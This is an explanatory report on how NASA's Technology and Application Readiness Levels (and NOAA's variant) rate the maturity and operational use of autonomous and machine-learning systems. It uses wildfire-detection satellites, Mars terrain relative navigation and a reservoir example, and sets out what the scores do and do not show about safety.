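# Technology and Application Readiness Levels as Tests of Whether Autonomous Systems Are Fit for Safety-Critical Use

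## What do readiness scores measure, and what were they made for?

A readiness level is a number that rates how far a technology, or a use of data, has progressed from an idea to routine service. NASA devised two such scales, both running from 1 to 9. Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs) rate how far engineers have demonstrated a technology, and Application Readiness Levels (ARLs) rate how far a data product has become part of someone's decisions. People now cite both for systems that sense, decide and act using machine learning, including some whose mistakes can kill people. In machine learning, software learns its rules from example data rather than getting them from a programmer.

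A satellite that detects wildfires shows why there are two scales. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which eight small satellites photograph the ground and a neural network on each one, a program trained on satellite pictures of fires, detects anything burning. The satellite radios down a text message with the place and time, and the fire service decides how to respond. The message is 5 kilobytes and the picture is about 20 megabytes, so the alert need not wait for the picture. OroraTech, a German company, has had eight similar satellites in "operational Beta" since March 2026, according to slides by Rashkovetsky (2026), and it offers automatic notices by email, SMS and WhatsApp.

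The TRL rates how ready the detector is to fly. At level 1, somebody has observed and reported the basic principles; at level 4, the parts work together on a laboratory bench; at level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions; and at level 9, the finished system has done its job in a real mission. Reviewers assign the level in a technology readiness assessment, where they examine test reports and other evidence. They rate a technology against a particular set of requirements. As two engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Beauchamp and Frerking (2023), stress in *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide*, a device that has qualified for Earth orbit does not keep its level for use on the surface of Mars.

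Whether the alert is ready to act on is a question for the ARL. NASA's Applied Sciences programme, which pays for practical uses of satellite data, modelled this scale on the TRL, but what climbs it is a use and not a device. At the bottom somebody has an idea that certain data could help with a certain decision; at the top an organisation relies on the data as a matter of routine. Part of the evidence therefore has to come from the user. An excellent fire map that no dispatcher opens has a low ARL, and a detector can fly for years before a duty officer agrees to send an engine on the strength of its message. (The letters are ambiguous. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, use ARL for "algorithm readiness level", which is a different scale.)

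### The job the scale was made for

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, drew up the first technology scale in 1974. It had seven levels, the highest of which stood for a system validated in space. NASA first defined the levels formally in 1989, in a paper that gave "the differing perceptions of the researchers and the mission planners" as its motive (quoted in *Technology readiness levels at 40*, Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015). A researcher could consider a device proven before a planner would risk a spacecraft on it. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) set out nine levels and gave the first detailed description of each. Level 8 is a completed and qualified system, and level 9 is a system that has completed a successful mission.

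Other institutions then adopted the scale for their own purposes. The US Department of Defense required TRLs in new procurement programmes from 2001, the European Space Agency had a handbook by 2008, and the International Organization for Standardization issued a version, ISO 16290, in 2013. In 2014 the European Union's research programme, Horizon 2020, began using TRLs in deciding what to fund, including in fields far outside space and defence. Some researchers cited by Hobbs and colleagues complain that the levels become less meaningful the further their use moves from the original context.

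The Defense Department wanted to avoid a familiar and expensive mistake, starting to build a weapon around a part that does not work yet. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had been pressing the point since 1999, and its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) reprints a comparison it made then. The Comanche helicopter entered development with five key technologies at TRL 3 or 5, and its cost grew by 101 per cent and its schedule by 120 per cent. An anti-armour munition with technologies at TRL 2 and 3 ran 88 per cent over cost and 62 per cent over schedule. A Hughes satellite with a solar array at TRL 6 and a Jaguar car with adaptive cruise control and voice controls at TRL 8 had no cost or schedule overruns. Four products are a small sample, and GAO concedes that changes of scope and funding also hurt the Comanche. But the comparison is good evidence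 of what the scale was for, because it records cost overruns and delays and does not cover accidents.

GAO's later cases reflect the same concern. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme combined 14 weapon systems with an information network. After five years and $12 billion, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The programme was cancelled in 2011.

Readiness scores are also used officially early in a project's life. US law bars a major defence programme from full development until an official certifies that its technology has been demonstrated in a relevant environment (a term explained below). NASA looks for TRL 6 at the preliminary design review. Both checks control spending decisions made before the final product exists. The decision to release a finished system for public use comes later, sometimes by years, and requires other evidence. Mankins acknowledged that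 levels 6 and 7 serve the confidence of managers more than the needs of research. GAO states that a readiness assessment reveals gaps in the evidence but does not assign a risk level to a project, so a separate risk assessment has to weigh those gaps.

TRLs form an ordinal scale, so their numbers rank the levels but do not mark equal distances between them. Mankins expected level 5 to cost several times as much as level 4, level 8 to be typically the most expensive, and level 9 to cost less than level 8. The steps are therefore unequal in cost, and nobody has shown that they are equal in any other respect. This makes averages of TRLs unreliable, so a system with one part at level 9 and another at level 3 cannot be assumed to be at level 6. Olechowski and colleagues report that Jimenez and Mavris raised a similar objection to a "system readiness level" that combines the scores of the parts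 and their connections into one value between 0 and 1.

### Maturity, reliability, safety and permission

A TRL measures maturity, but someone who calls a system "ready" may instead mean that it is reliable, safe, or permitted to operate.

Maturity is how far developers have taken a technology and shown it to work under increasingly realistic tests. A maturity rating describes past work and can become outdated. Experts whom GAO consulted say a rating stays valid for between one and six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. Redesign also lowers maturity. In Mankins's example, a new engine for a launcher already in service starts over at a lower level, although a system keeps its level 9 rating after small fixes following launch. The 1995 definitions do not settle whether retraining a neural network every few months counts as a small fix or a redesign.

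Reliability is the probability that a system does its job under stated conditions, over a stated time or number of tries. Estimating it requires a count of tries and failures, but the definition of level 9 doesn't specify how many successful mission operations are needed. Hawkins and colleagues require their fire service to identify 95 per cent of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures. A TRL could be evidence that the service meets that figure only if the assessors had written it into the requirements and then checked enough fires to test it, and readers can't tell from a score of 9 alone whether they did.

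Safety is about harm, which engineers usually assess through risk, a combination of an event's probability and its severity. In the US military's risk matrix, which Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, a remote chance of catastrophe ranks as "serious", while a frequent event of negligible severity ranks only as "medium". A reliable system can therefore be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. It can also be unsafe if it does exactly what its specification demands and the specification is wrong. An unreliable system can also be safe. For example, a fire detector that misses half of all fires does no harm as long as nobody relies on it.

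Once people rely on it, the detector becomes safety-critical, meaning that its failure can cause death, injury or severe damage. Hawkins and colleagues name two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they respond to a false alarm and are then unavailable for a real fire. The severity of each hazard depends on what other detection methods are in use, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that emergency services do not rely on satellites alone. To argue that such hazards are under control, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting in this safety case is Oregon, so anyone who wanted to use the same satellites to monitor Siberia would have to go through the argument again.

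Finally, permission to use a system comes from an authority. NASA's engineering handbook, which Hobbs and colleagues follow, distinguishes qualification from certification. Qualification tests show that a design meets its requirements, with margin, in the conditions its makers expect. In certification, an authority audits the evidence and clears the design for use. The TRL scale blurs this distinction by labelling level 8 "flight qualified", which a reader could easily mistake for permission to fly. An authority may reject a mature system because it could do too much harm. It may also let an immature one fly over empty desert so that its makers can learn from the flight.

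### Readiness and levels of autonomy

Readiness scores are often confused with scores for autonomy, which is a system's capacity to pursue goals and make decisions within delegated limits, without outside control. NASA reserves the word "automation" for equipment that follows preplanned instructions. By the first definition, the fire satellite has narrow autonomy. It decides what counts as a fire and sends that message ahead of its other data, but it cannot dispatch anybody.

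Levels of autonomy grade how much a system decides. The best known come from SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, and run from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a human drives, with help such as lane centring. At levels 3 and 4, the car drives itself in limited conditions. A level 3 car may still prompt the human to take over, while a level 4 car may have no steering wheel. A level 5 car drives itself safely in all conditions. Aviation has a similar scale.

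SAE levels describe who is in control of a vehicle, not how well the system has been tested, so a company that announces a "Level 4" vehicle has not yet disclosed anything about its testing. In GAO's comparison, the Jaguar's adaptive cruise control stood at TRL 8, close to the top of the readiness scale, but it belongs at the bottom of the SAE scale because it is a driver's aid. A drawing of a car without a steering wheel would be the opposite case, at SAE level 4 but no higher than TRL 2.

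Readiness and autonomy are not wholly independent, because a more autonomous system gives the tests more to cover. Hobbs and colleagues argue that ordinary TRLs assume a human controller, who brings values and a sense of context that an engineered controller lacks. Without that human, the same demonstrations are less reassuring.

### Where the tests take place, and what changes in use

A TRL depends heavily on the test setting. The operational environment is the real setting in which the final system will work. A relevant environment is a test setting that reproduces the operating conditions that most stress the new technology, and it can leave out the others. For the fire satellite's computer, a chamber that imitates the vacuum and temperatures of orbit may be relevant enough. Vacuum doesn't stress the neural network, but some images do, such as those of thick cloud and smoke, which can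 look as bright as fire in the infrared bands, as Heydrich, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) note in *Advancing Canadian wildfire technology through onboard processing and on the ground collaboration*. An assessor who tests for the wrong stress will assign a higher level than the system's performance justifies.

GAO warns that organisations often interpret "relevant environment" and "operational environment" differently. At level 7, for example, Mankins requires a prototype demonstration in space. The handbook of the European space standards body, ECSS (2017), specifies a model that demonstrates performance "for the operational environment", which could be met by a test on the ground.

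Machine learning adds another problem, distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. Heydrich and colleagues encountered it with a small Canadian satellite launched in June 2025. They had trained their fire-detection models on images from other instruments, with infrared bands in which flames stand out. Their satellite carries a camera for red, green and blue light, which detects smoke better than fire. The team expected this difference and built the mission partly to study it, by retraining the models on the ground and sending the new versions to the satellite. Still, the models' pre-launch scores are a poor guide to their performance in orbit.

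Engineers can catch such a shift before it hurts anyone by running the system in shadow mode, where it receives live inputs but its outputs control nothing. The Canadian team does something close to this when it checks its smoke images against hotspots from established fire services. A system that has to be in control needs another kind of protection. The usual candidate is run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor overrides the autonomous controller when it is about to cross a safety limit. For a spacecraft that steers itself, the limit might be a minimum distance from its neighbour, which a simple monitor can check even if the controller is too complicated for anyone to analyse. Run-time assurance seems harder to apply to a fire detector, because a monitor could only catch a missed fire by detecting fires itself.

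## How does a technology earn its TRL?

A technology moves up the TRL scale when its engineers predict how it will perform and then confirm those predictions in tests, under conditions closer to real use at each stage. NASA defines the levels in *Systems Engineering Processes and Requirements* (NPR 7123.1D, 2023), a directive that is mandatory for its employees. The directive took effect on 5 July 2023, was last amended in February 2024 and remains in force until July 2028. NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* (Kimmel, Beauchamp et al., 2020), which is advisory, explains how to apply the definitions.

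The worked example is terrain relative navigation, which lets a Mars lander find its own position and steer away from hazards. NASA explains that controllers on Earth can locate a spacecraft accurately just before it enters the atmosphere, but that 3 kilometres above the ground the error is too large for precise navigation. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* describes a solution in two parts. The Lander Vision System photographs the ground during the descent, matches landmarks to a map and estimates the lander's position to within about 40 metres. Safe Target Selection then chooses a landing point clear of the hazards that analysts had already found in pictures from orbit. Nobody on Earth can step in, because a radio signal takes minutes to arrive. The function is therefore autonomous, although it compares images with a fixed calculation rather than a trained neural network.

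### Concept: levels 1 to 3

The evidence for level 1 is a peer-reviewed account of the research behind the idea. Terrain relative navigation reached this level in 1989, when a study for a Mars sample-return mission explored ways to land at a chosen point.

Level 2 requires a practical application, which may still be speculative. The only evidence NASA demands is a written description of its feasibility and benefits. Terrain navigation took another 15 years to reach this level. In 2004 NASA called for proposals for a technology test mission, Space Technology 9, and engineers responded by describing a concept for navigating by terrain, its benefits and the performance they wanted on various bodies in the solar system.

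Level 3 is proof of concept, in which analysis and laboratory experiments confirm predictions about the quantities that matter most. In 2005 researchers funded by NASA's Mars technology programme showed that an onboard computer could match features in pictures taken during descent with those in pictures from orbit. The definition of level 3 requires analytical "and" experimental proof, but a summary table in NASA's guide has "and/or", so assessors could award the level for calculations alone.

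### Development: levels 4 to 6

At level 4 the engineers have a breadboard, a rough working model that demonstrates function only and may be spread out on a bench. Its laboratory results must agree with their predictions, and the engineers must also define the relevant environment for later tests. One of NASA's examples shows how modest this standard is: a 100-kilowatt plasma engine that had run for ten hours in total, never for more than three minutes at a time. Terrain relative navigation reached level 4 in 2007. A small research rocket had recorded pictures and motion data while flying a path that imitated a Mars landing, and engineers later ran the algorithms on the recording. The results agreed with predictions, but the software had not steered a vehicle or had to run in real time during a descent.

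For level 5, engineers build a brassboard, a sturdier model that uses as much of the final product as possible, and test it in a relevant environment. They also document what will change at full size. In NASA's example of a 6-metre space telescope, they test 1-metre mirrors at 30 kelvin and extrapolate the results. The Lander Vision System reached level 5 in 2013. It used a commercial camera and motion sensor, and prototype computing hardware that engineers could later develop for flight. It worked in real time and met its processing-time requirements in the laboratory, and its short-range results scaled well to the distances of a Mars landing.

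To reach Level 6, a high-fidelity prototype of a whole system or subsystem must perform in a relevant environment under the conditions most likely to make it fail. In 2015 engineers completed the prototype Lander Vision System and ran it in real time on a crewed helicopter over many kinds of scenes. They also put the preliminary design through a formal review and extensively simulated the coming landing.

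### Flight: levels 7 to 9

A technology reaches level 7 when a prototype works in the operational environment. One of NASA's examples is the small rover on the Mars Pathfinder mission, because it served as a demonstration for later rovers. Most technologies skip this level, since a separate trip into space is worth paying for only when nothing else will reduce the risk enough. For ground equipment that supports launches, Kimmel and colleagues suggest running the new technology in shadow mode beside the existing one, which is a cheaper way to gain experience.

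The guide cites two flights on Earth as evidence that terrain relative navigation reached level 7. Engineers mounted the prototype on a small rocket that takes off and lands vertically, and the prototype guided the rocket to two pinpoint landings. For the first time in the sequence, the system's position estimates steered a vehicle. The guide dates level 7 to 2015, but the Jet Propulsion Laboratory dates the flights to 2014.

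At level 8, the final product has passed its qualification tests in its final configuration. The Cassini and Galileo spacecraft were at level 8 after they had qualified but before they flew. The Lander Vision System took five years to get there from level 7. Engineers finished the hardware and delivered it for installation in the spacecraft in 2018, and they completed the software in 2019. A further helicopter test matched the simulations, and the last verification work ended in April 2020. The engineers couldn't rehearse the complete landing on Earth because using an actual rocket would have cost too much. According to Fierce Electronics' *How Perseverance landed on Mars with its terrain nav system*, they relied on hundreds of simulations and on helicopter flights at heights of up to 2.6 miles.

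Level 9 requires successful operation in an actual mission, with documented results. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory reports that the Perseverance rover landed in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021, within 5 metres of the point its landing system had targeted. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* gives the requirement as 60 metres. That one landing was enough for level 9, regardless of how much it shows about whether the next landing would succeed.

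NASA added terrain relative navigation to a landing system that had already worked on an earlier mission. It connected the two through a simple interface that, according to *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (Johnson, 2021), "does no harm" to the older equipment. The rover could still have landed without the new navigation, though presumably with a greater chance of hitting a cliff or a rock. This fallback was important to the mission's safety, but the TRL does not record it.

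### What assessors compare

The success criteria for levels 4 to 7 all begin with the same requirement, documented test performance that agrees with analytical predictions. The levels differ in how much the technology does, how well its engineers can predict its behaviour, what they have built, how much of the system they have put together and where they have tested it. The table condenses Kimmel and colleagues' scheme for these factors, starting at level 3, the first level to involve predictions.

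| Level | Function shown | Analysis | Build | Integration | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Proof of concept | Low fidelity | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| 4 | Basic | Medium fidelity | Breadboard | Component or assembly | Laboratory |
| 5 | Basic | Medium fidelity | Brassboard | Component or assembly | Relevant |
| 6 | As required | Medium fidelity | Prototype | Subsystem or system | Relevant |
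| 7 | As required | High fidelity | Prototype or engineering unit | Subsystem or system | Operational |
| 8 | As required | High fidelity | Flight unit | System | Project's own verification tests |
| 9 | As required | High fidelity | Flight unit | System | Operational |

Fidelity of analysis is the least obvious factor and perhaps the most demanding. A low-fidelity analysis predicts performance at a single design point and may rely on rules of thumb. A medium-fidelity analysis uses simple physics-based equations, covers the factors that limit the technology's life, and includes an estimate of its uncertainty. In a high-fidelity analysis, engineers model nearly every relevant parameter using statistical methods and detailed computer codes. From level 4 to level 7, engineers must make their predictions before the test. Assessors then ask whether the technology did anything the engineers had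 not predicted and, if so, whether the engineers found the root cause and judged the effect acceptable.

A device would therefore have difficulty reaching level 4 if its makers could not explain why it worked, even if it worked in every trial. This requirement suits an engine or a mirror, whose behaviour follows from known physics. It is harder to say what the "first order" equation would be for a neural network used to detect fires through smoke, and Kimmel and colleagues do not discuss the case.

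If long life is an important requirement, engineers also have to deal with wear. By level 4 they should know which mechanisms could wear the technology out, and by level 5 they should have characterised those mechanisms by testing or with a validated model. At level 6 they show that the technology can withstand them, and they complete the full life tests by level 8.

Terrain relative navigation doesn't fit the environment column very well. Its evidence for level 5 came from a laboratory, although the level calls for a relevant environment. One could argue that this score was fair because the main stress on the system at that stage was having to finish its calculations in time, which a bench test can reproduce. The score at level 7 is harder to defend. In their questions for that level, Kimmel and colleagues ask for a prototype "demonstrated in space", but the test rocket rose about 325 metres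 above the Earth's surface. Since projects may skip level 7, a generous score there probably did the mission no harm. But an outsider who heard in 2015 that the system was at TRL 7 could reasonably have concluded that it had already flown in space.

NASA's own publications also differ on level 6. The directive and the guide both require the prototype to work in a "relevant environment". *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a web page of NASA's Earth Science Technology Office, uses "operational environment" in its definition of level 6 but "relevant" in the hardware description beside it. The office funds Earth-observing technology, so the difference could affect a fire detector. Tests in a vacuum chamber might earn the detector level 6 under the directive but not under the web page's definition.

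The odd wording is probably left over from an older edition. In 2017 NASA's version of the page referred readers to NPR 7123.1B, two editions before the current one. NASA had replaced that edition's table of levels in March 2014 with one from a different directive. NPR 7123.1 takes precedence where NASA's directives conflict over the definitions, so "relevant" is the wording to use. Anyone comparing older scores would still need to know which table the assessors used.

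### The assessment in five steps

In a technology readiness assessment, the developer and the customer (whoever is paying) first agree on what the technology has to do, in what environment and, where it matters, for how long.

The second step is to identify the new technology, because NASA often rates only the elements that count as new. Kimmel and colleagues provide a flow chart for sorting each element into one of three groups. "Heritage" elements have already done the same job in operation, in conditions at least as harsh, and come from an unchanged manufacturing process. "Standard engineering" covers new designs within the bounds of what engineers have already demonstrated. Anything beyond those bounds is new technology. For example, a data connection of 10 kilobits per second is standard engineering, while one of 10 terabits per second would be new technology.

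The third step is to decide how much of the system to assemble for the test. To save money, NASA generally tests the smallest assembly that shows the new behaviour, as long as its connections to the rest of the system are ordinary. If the parts might do something together that none of them does alone, engineers have to test a larger assembly.

Assessors then rate each new element using a list of questions for the level it is supposed to have reached. The questions cover the agreement with the customer, the analysis, the test results and the documents. Each needs a satisfactory answer backed by objective evidence, such as a test report or a signed document, so an element with excellent test results can still fail if a requirement has not been agreed. Finally, the assessors work out a level for the whole system under the minimum rule, by which the system can be no more ready than its least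 ready essential part.

The question lists stop at level 7. NASA relies on the review at which the project delivers its flight product for level 8, and on the certification of flight readiness for level 9. Each project has its own set of reviews. The guide therefore offers the least detailed method for the levels that sound most like approval for use.

Independent review is optional. A project may assess itself, use peer reviewers or ask its NASA centre to certify the result. At the Ames Research Center, the lead researcher starts with a self-assessment, and a panel then reviews the supporting material, which can consist of slides, informal summaries or emails. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory can convene a board from outside the project, but the board only advises. Beauchamp and Frerking, who helped to write the guide, encourage outside review, and they list technologists' habit of overestimating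 readiness among the problems that led to the guide. "TRL 6" alone does not show how closely the claim was checked, so a customer should ask for the assessment report, which has to summarise the evidence for each score.

### Why level 6 comes before the preliminary design review

At the preliminary design review, NASA decides whether a design is sound enough to work out in detail. An ordinary new design can still exist only on paper at this stage. Its engineers build a test unit before the next major review, the critical design review, and the flight unit after that. For new technology, engineers also build a prototype and test it in a relevant environment before the preliminary review. Once the technology has reached level 6, Kimmel and colleagues consider its risk "roughly equivalent" to that of an ordinary new design, and it can follow the same path from there.

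Reaching level 6 by the preliminary design review helps a project avoid overruns like the Comanche helicopter's. In GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* for 2024, 11 projects reported critical technologies, and nine of them had brought them to level 6 by that review. The projects made these assessments themselves.

Reaching level 6 by the review is a strong custom, but it has exceptions. The review's success criteria in NASA's directive call for new technology to have reached "an adequate state of readiness", or for the project to have viable backup options, without specifying a level. A project short of money may also decide, after assessing the risk, to go ahead below level 6. NASA's *Assessment of TRL in AO-Based Evaluations* (2018) records that NASA accepted level 5 at the review for some technology demonstration missions. This seems sensible, because those missions exist to try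 out unproven equipment.

Level 6 also does not indicate how hard it will be to reach the remaining levels. Beauchamp and Frerking note that the guide does not inform users about the risk of getting from level 6 to level 9 or about readiness for manufacture. In its *Systems Engineering Handbook*, NASA pairs the TRL with a separate rating, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, which estimates what it will take to move a technology from one level to the next.

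### A level holds only for stated requirements

Assessors rate a technology against particular requirements, so the same technology can have two levels at once. In an example from Kimmel and colleagues, a technology that has worked in low Earth orbit is at TRL 9 for another mission to observe the Earth but may be at TRL 4 for a landing on Venus.

The requirements also become more specific as the level rises. Up to level 4, engineers can work towards a general class of missions, such as landings on planets. At level 6 they need the requirements of a particular mission, but they don't have to test all of them. The developer and customer list every design requirement and agree on a shorter list to test for a given level. This gap is important for a safety-critical function, because a requirement about rare and dangerous conditions could be on the design list and still be untested at level 6.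 One has to read the test requirements to find out whether it was tested.

The same logic applies to reusing flown designs. According to NASA's handbook, a system whose architecture and environment have both changed drops to TRL 5 at first. Assessors may raise it to 6 or 7 if the new conditions are similar enough to the old ones, but it is no longer at TRL 9. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory mentions Europa, Titan and the Moon as places where future missions might use terrain relative navigation. Under this rule, the landing in Jezero Crater would not qualify the technology as TRL 9 for any of them, because the maps, the lighting and the appearance of the ground would all differ.

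The Goddard Space Flight Center has more detailed rules, which Kimmel and colleagues reprint. A component built to the same drawings as one that has flown, for the same environment, is at TRL 9. If the component or the environment is only similar, the component is at TRL 7, provided that nobody expects the difference to affect it. That last condition requires the most judgement. Engineers who reuse a design usually expect it to work, so the rule's reliability depends on how well their expectations are checked. NASA's handbook warns that projects which overlook the work of adapting a flown system often rush important development steps.

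A flight record also counts fully only for the team that built the equipment. In 2018, NASA's evaluators found that some proposals claimed heritage from equipment designed and built by institutions outside the proposing team. They objected that recreating someone else's design lowers its TRL because the copy will not be identical. The original shows that such a device is feasible, but it does not put the new one at TRL 6.

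### Why ready parts do not make a ready system

The same evaluators complained of proposals that rated the components and then gave the system the same level. A system built from TRL 6 components is not necessarily at TRL 6. The minimum rule sets only an upper limit, because integrating the components can leave the system less ready than any of them. According to NASA's handbook, engineers use their combined judgement to decide how much lower the system's level should be.

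If engineers arrange flight-proven parts in a new way to get performance that none of them has delivered, Kimmel and colleagues would hold the new system below TRL 6 until someone had assembled it and tested that performance. They would waive further environmental tests if each part was going to work in the same conditions as before.

Beauchamp and Frerking are stricter about individual parts, which they say can reach at most TRL 5 in isolation. But they allow a system to reach TRL 6 without being tested as a whole if all its new parts have reached TRL 5 against the system's own requirements. Analysis must also show that the connections between the parts are standard engineering and that no new behaviour emerges when the parts work together.

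That exemption would be hard to use for an autonomous function, whose performance usually depends on how its parts interact. On Mars, the 60-metre requirement covered errors in choosing the target, estimating the lander's position and steering, and engineers gave each source a share of the total. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory attributes the accurate position estimate partly to the sensors' alignment with one another, which testing a camera alone could not have checked.

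### Software

Terrain relative navigation is a surprising model case for the guide. Much of the technology is software, and its early TRLs were based on tests of algorithms, but the guide's first footnote excludes "the maturity of software itself" and refers readers to a separate NASA directive on software engineering. Beauchamp and Frerking explain that NASA removed software TRLs from the guide because they were not standard among software engineers.

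The current edition of NASA's directive, issued six months after Beauchamp and Frerking gave that explanation, still has a software description for every level. At level 4, developers have joined the most important pieces of code and checked that they work together. By level 5 the software runs from end to end in a relevant environment, and at level 6 a prototype handles "full-scale, realistic problems". At level 7 most of the bugs must be gone. At levels 8 and 9 the software must be "thoroughly debugged" and have complete documentation, and at level 9 it must also have worked in the operational environment and have continuing support. Because they are in the directive, these definitions are binding, but NASA's assessment guide offers no method for applying them.

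A team could still lose points for neglecting software. In 2018 NASA's evaluators said that rating only the hardware was a common cause of a "major weakness" in proposals, and they required any new software approach to reach level 6 as well. The Earth Science Technology Office acknowledged in 2017 that technologies such as information systems needed "more precise categories" than the basic definitions.

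The directive uses the phrase "thoroughly debugged" but gives no number of tests, no acceptable rate of remaining faults and no way to distinguish thorough debugging from ordinary debugging. For conventional code, other rules partly make up for this. NASA also requires software to meet the criteria of its software engineering handbook at design reviews, and level 8 calls for completed verification and validation.

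Machine learning poses a more basic difficulty. A neural network with no bugs in its code can still miss a fire because the pictures it learned from included too few fires of that kind. The software descriptions mention data only once, at level 2, where developers experiment with synthetic data, and they set no conditions for the data that a system learns from. A developer could change which fires a detector misses by retraining it on new pictures, without changing the debugged code.

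## How does a data system earn its ARL?

A data application moves up the ARL scale when its developers show that the data are sound and that a particular organisation can make better decisions with them. NASA's Applied Sciences programme sets milestones for nine levels, grouped into three phases. Most levels combine a technical milestone, about data and software, with one about the people who will use them. The technical milestones closely follow the TRL scale, but most of the milestones about people have no counterpart there.

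In a hypothetical example, the manager of a reservoir has to release enough water each spring to make room for snowmelt while keeping enough for the summer. The manager estimates the snow from a handful of measuring stations. A team of scientists believes satellite maps would give a better estimate.

### Discovery and feasibility: levels 1 to 3

A team can reach the first two levels without building any of the system. At level 1, it has research results that might help with a practical decision, and an idea of how they would help. At level 2, it has chosen to improve the decision about the reservoir's spring release and has worked out that an eventual system would need snow maps, a model of melting and a weekly report to the reservoir.

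Level 3 is harder. The team tests each component separately and makes a convincing case that the application is viable. It also describes the user's decision in detail, including how well the user decides without the new data. At the reservoir, the scientists would have to find out who sets the release, when and by what rule, and how far off the estimates have been in past years. Without that baseline, nobody could tell later whether the maps had improved the decision.

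A project with excellent science can fail here. For example, maps that only become reliable in May cannot help with a release that has to happen by 1 April. A TRL assessment also begins with the customer's needs, but it turns them into requirements for the device. Assessors don't ask how well the customer was managing before.

### Development and validation: levels 4 to 6

At level 4, the team joins the components and solves the technical problems of making them work together, much as engineers do at TRL 4. It must also identify and deal with organisational problems. For example, nobody at the reservoir may be on duty when the report arrives, the dam's owner and the flood authority may disagree about who is allowed to act on it, or the staff may trust the maps too little or too much. NASA puts this milestone before the first full prototype, which seems wise, because a team that discovers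 such problems after building the system may have built the wrong one.

At level 5, the team has a working prototype with realistic supporting elements and states how much the application could improve the decision, for instance in cost, function or delivery time. At level 6, the team tests the prototype in a simulated operational environment and demonstrates the projected improvement. The scientists could replay ten past springs, giving the manager only the data available at the time, and compare the manager's releases with those actually made.

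To advance on the TRL scale, engineers also have to make a prediction and confirm it, but they predict how a device will behave. The ARL prediction is about a decision, which is harder to test. Ten springs might not include a dangerous flood, and a manager in a replay knows that no town is at risk. NASA also doesn't specify the size or kind of improvement required, so a team could meet the milestone with an estimate that was no more accurate than the old one but arrived a week sooner.

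### Integration into a partner's decisions: levels 7 to 9

At level 7, the team brings the prototype into the partner's operations and demonstrates it in the actual decision it is meant to support. At level 8, the finished system works as expected in the user's environment, the staff are trained and have the documentation, and the user has approved the application for use in that decision. At level 9, the application is in sustained and repeated use.

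The approval required at level 8 gives the partner a veto that no customer has over a TRL. Engineers can establish by testing that a camera is qualified for flight, but a reservoir manager can refuse excellent maps for any reason or none. The manager's approval is not certification, because it comes from the organisation that expects to benefit, which may not be the one harmed if the data are wrong, and people who live below the dam have no say at any of the nine levels.

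ARL 9 requires more operating experience than TRL 9, which terrain relative navigation reached with one landing. Repeated use gives rare failures more chances to appear. But NASA does not specify how many seasons of use count as "sustained", and nobody has to record how the decisions turned out.

### Every earlier milestone must be complete

A project can claim a level only if it has completed all the earlier milestones. If the scientists had never described the manager's decision, the snow maps would stay low on the scale, however good the software was. This is stricter than the minimum rule for TRLs, because the least ready part of an application may be its staff, such as a night shift that hasn't been trained.

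The rule leaves some doubt about whether a project "at level 5" has finished level 5 or only started it. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency responsible for weather forecasts, includes a milestone chart adapted from NASA's in its *NAO 216-105B Procedural Handbook* (2017). Under the chart's instructions, a project at level 5 must have completed every milestone above that level in the chart and should be working on those "at or below" it. This most naturally means that the project has finished level 4. Yet NOAA (2023), in definitions for its space weather centre, says a project achieves a level once it has accomplished all the elements described for that level. The same project could therefore be at level 5 under the handbook and level 4 under the space weather definitions.

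The table compares NASA's two scales.

| | TRL | ARL |
|---|---|---|
| What the score rates | A technology, against stated requirements | A use of data in a particular organisation's decision |
| Environment at level 4 | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| Environment at levels 5 and 6 | Relevant environment | Relevant environment, with simulated operations at level 6 |
| Environment at level 7 | Operational environment, such as space | The partner's own operations |
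| Main evidence at levels 4 to 6 | Test results that agree with engineers' predictions | A working prototype, and a projected and then demonstrated improvement in the decision |
| Evidence for level 8 | Final product qualified by test | Final system tested, staff trained, user's approval given |
| Evidence for level 9 | Success in an actual mission | Sustained and repeated use |
| Who judges | The project, peer reviewers or a NASA centre | The project team, with the user's approval needed at level 8 |

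TRL and ARL assessments require different evidence at the middle levels, and the difference matters most for machine learning. TRL assessors want a physical analysis that predicts the test results. The ARL milestones require an application to help, but they don't require an explanation of why it helps. A neural network whose workings are obscure can therefore advance more easily on the ARL scale, provided that its users like the results.

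### NOAA's readiness levels

NASA usually develops an application and hands it to somebody else. NOAA also runs its own services, so it needs a scale for moving research into them. According to its handbook, NOAA modeled its nine readiness levels on NASA's TRL. It dropped the word "technology" because much of what it produces, such as advice on managing fisheries, is not technology in the usual sense. It took the chart of milestones from NASA's other scale, the ARL.

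Levels 1 and 2 are basic and applied research, and level 3 is proof of concept. Researchers validate the system in a laboratory at level 4 and in a relevant environment at level 5. Levels 6 and 7 are demonstrations, with level 7 held in near-real conditions. Level 8 requires a final system that works in the user's environment, completed training and documentation, and approval from an operator or user. Level 9 is routine use. Like NASA, NOAA applies the minimum rule, so a project that combines two off-the-shelf products at level 9 with new software at level 4 is at level 4.

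NOAA adds guidance on project management that NASA's milestones lack. Users should be increasingly involved from level 3. By level 4, a project should have a business case that covers the system's lifetime running costs, and NOAA recommends that researchers and users agree on a transition plan before the project goes further. The plan should include "off ramps", which are arrangements for abandoning a project that misses its targets. These help with safety as well as budgets because they give managers a respectable way to stop a project.

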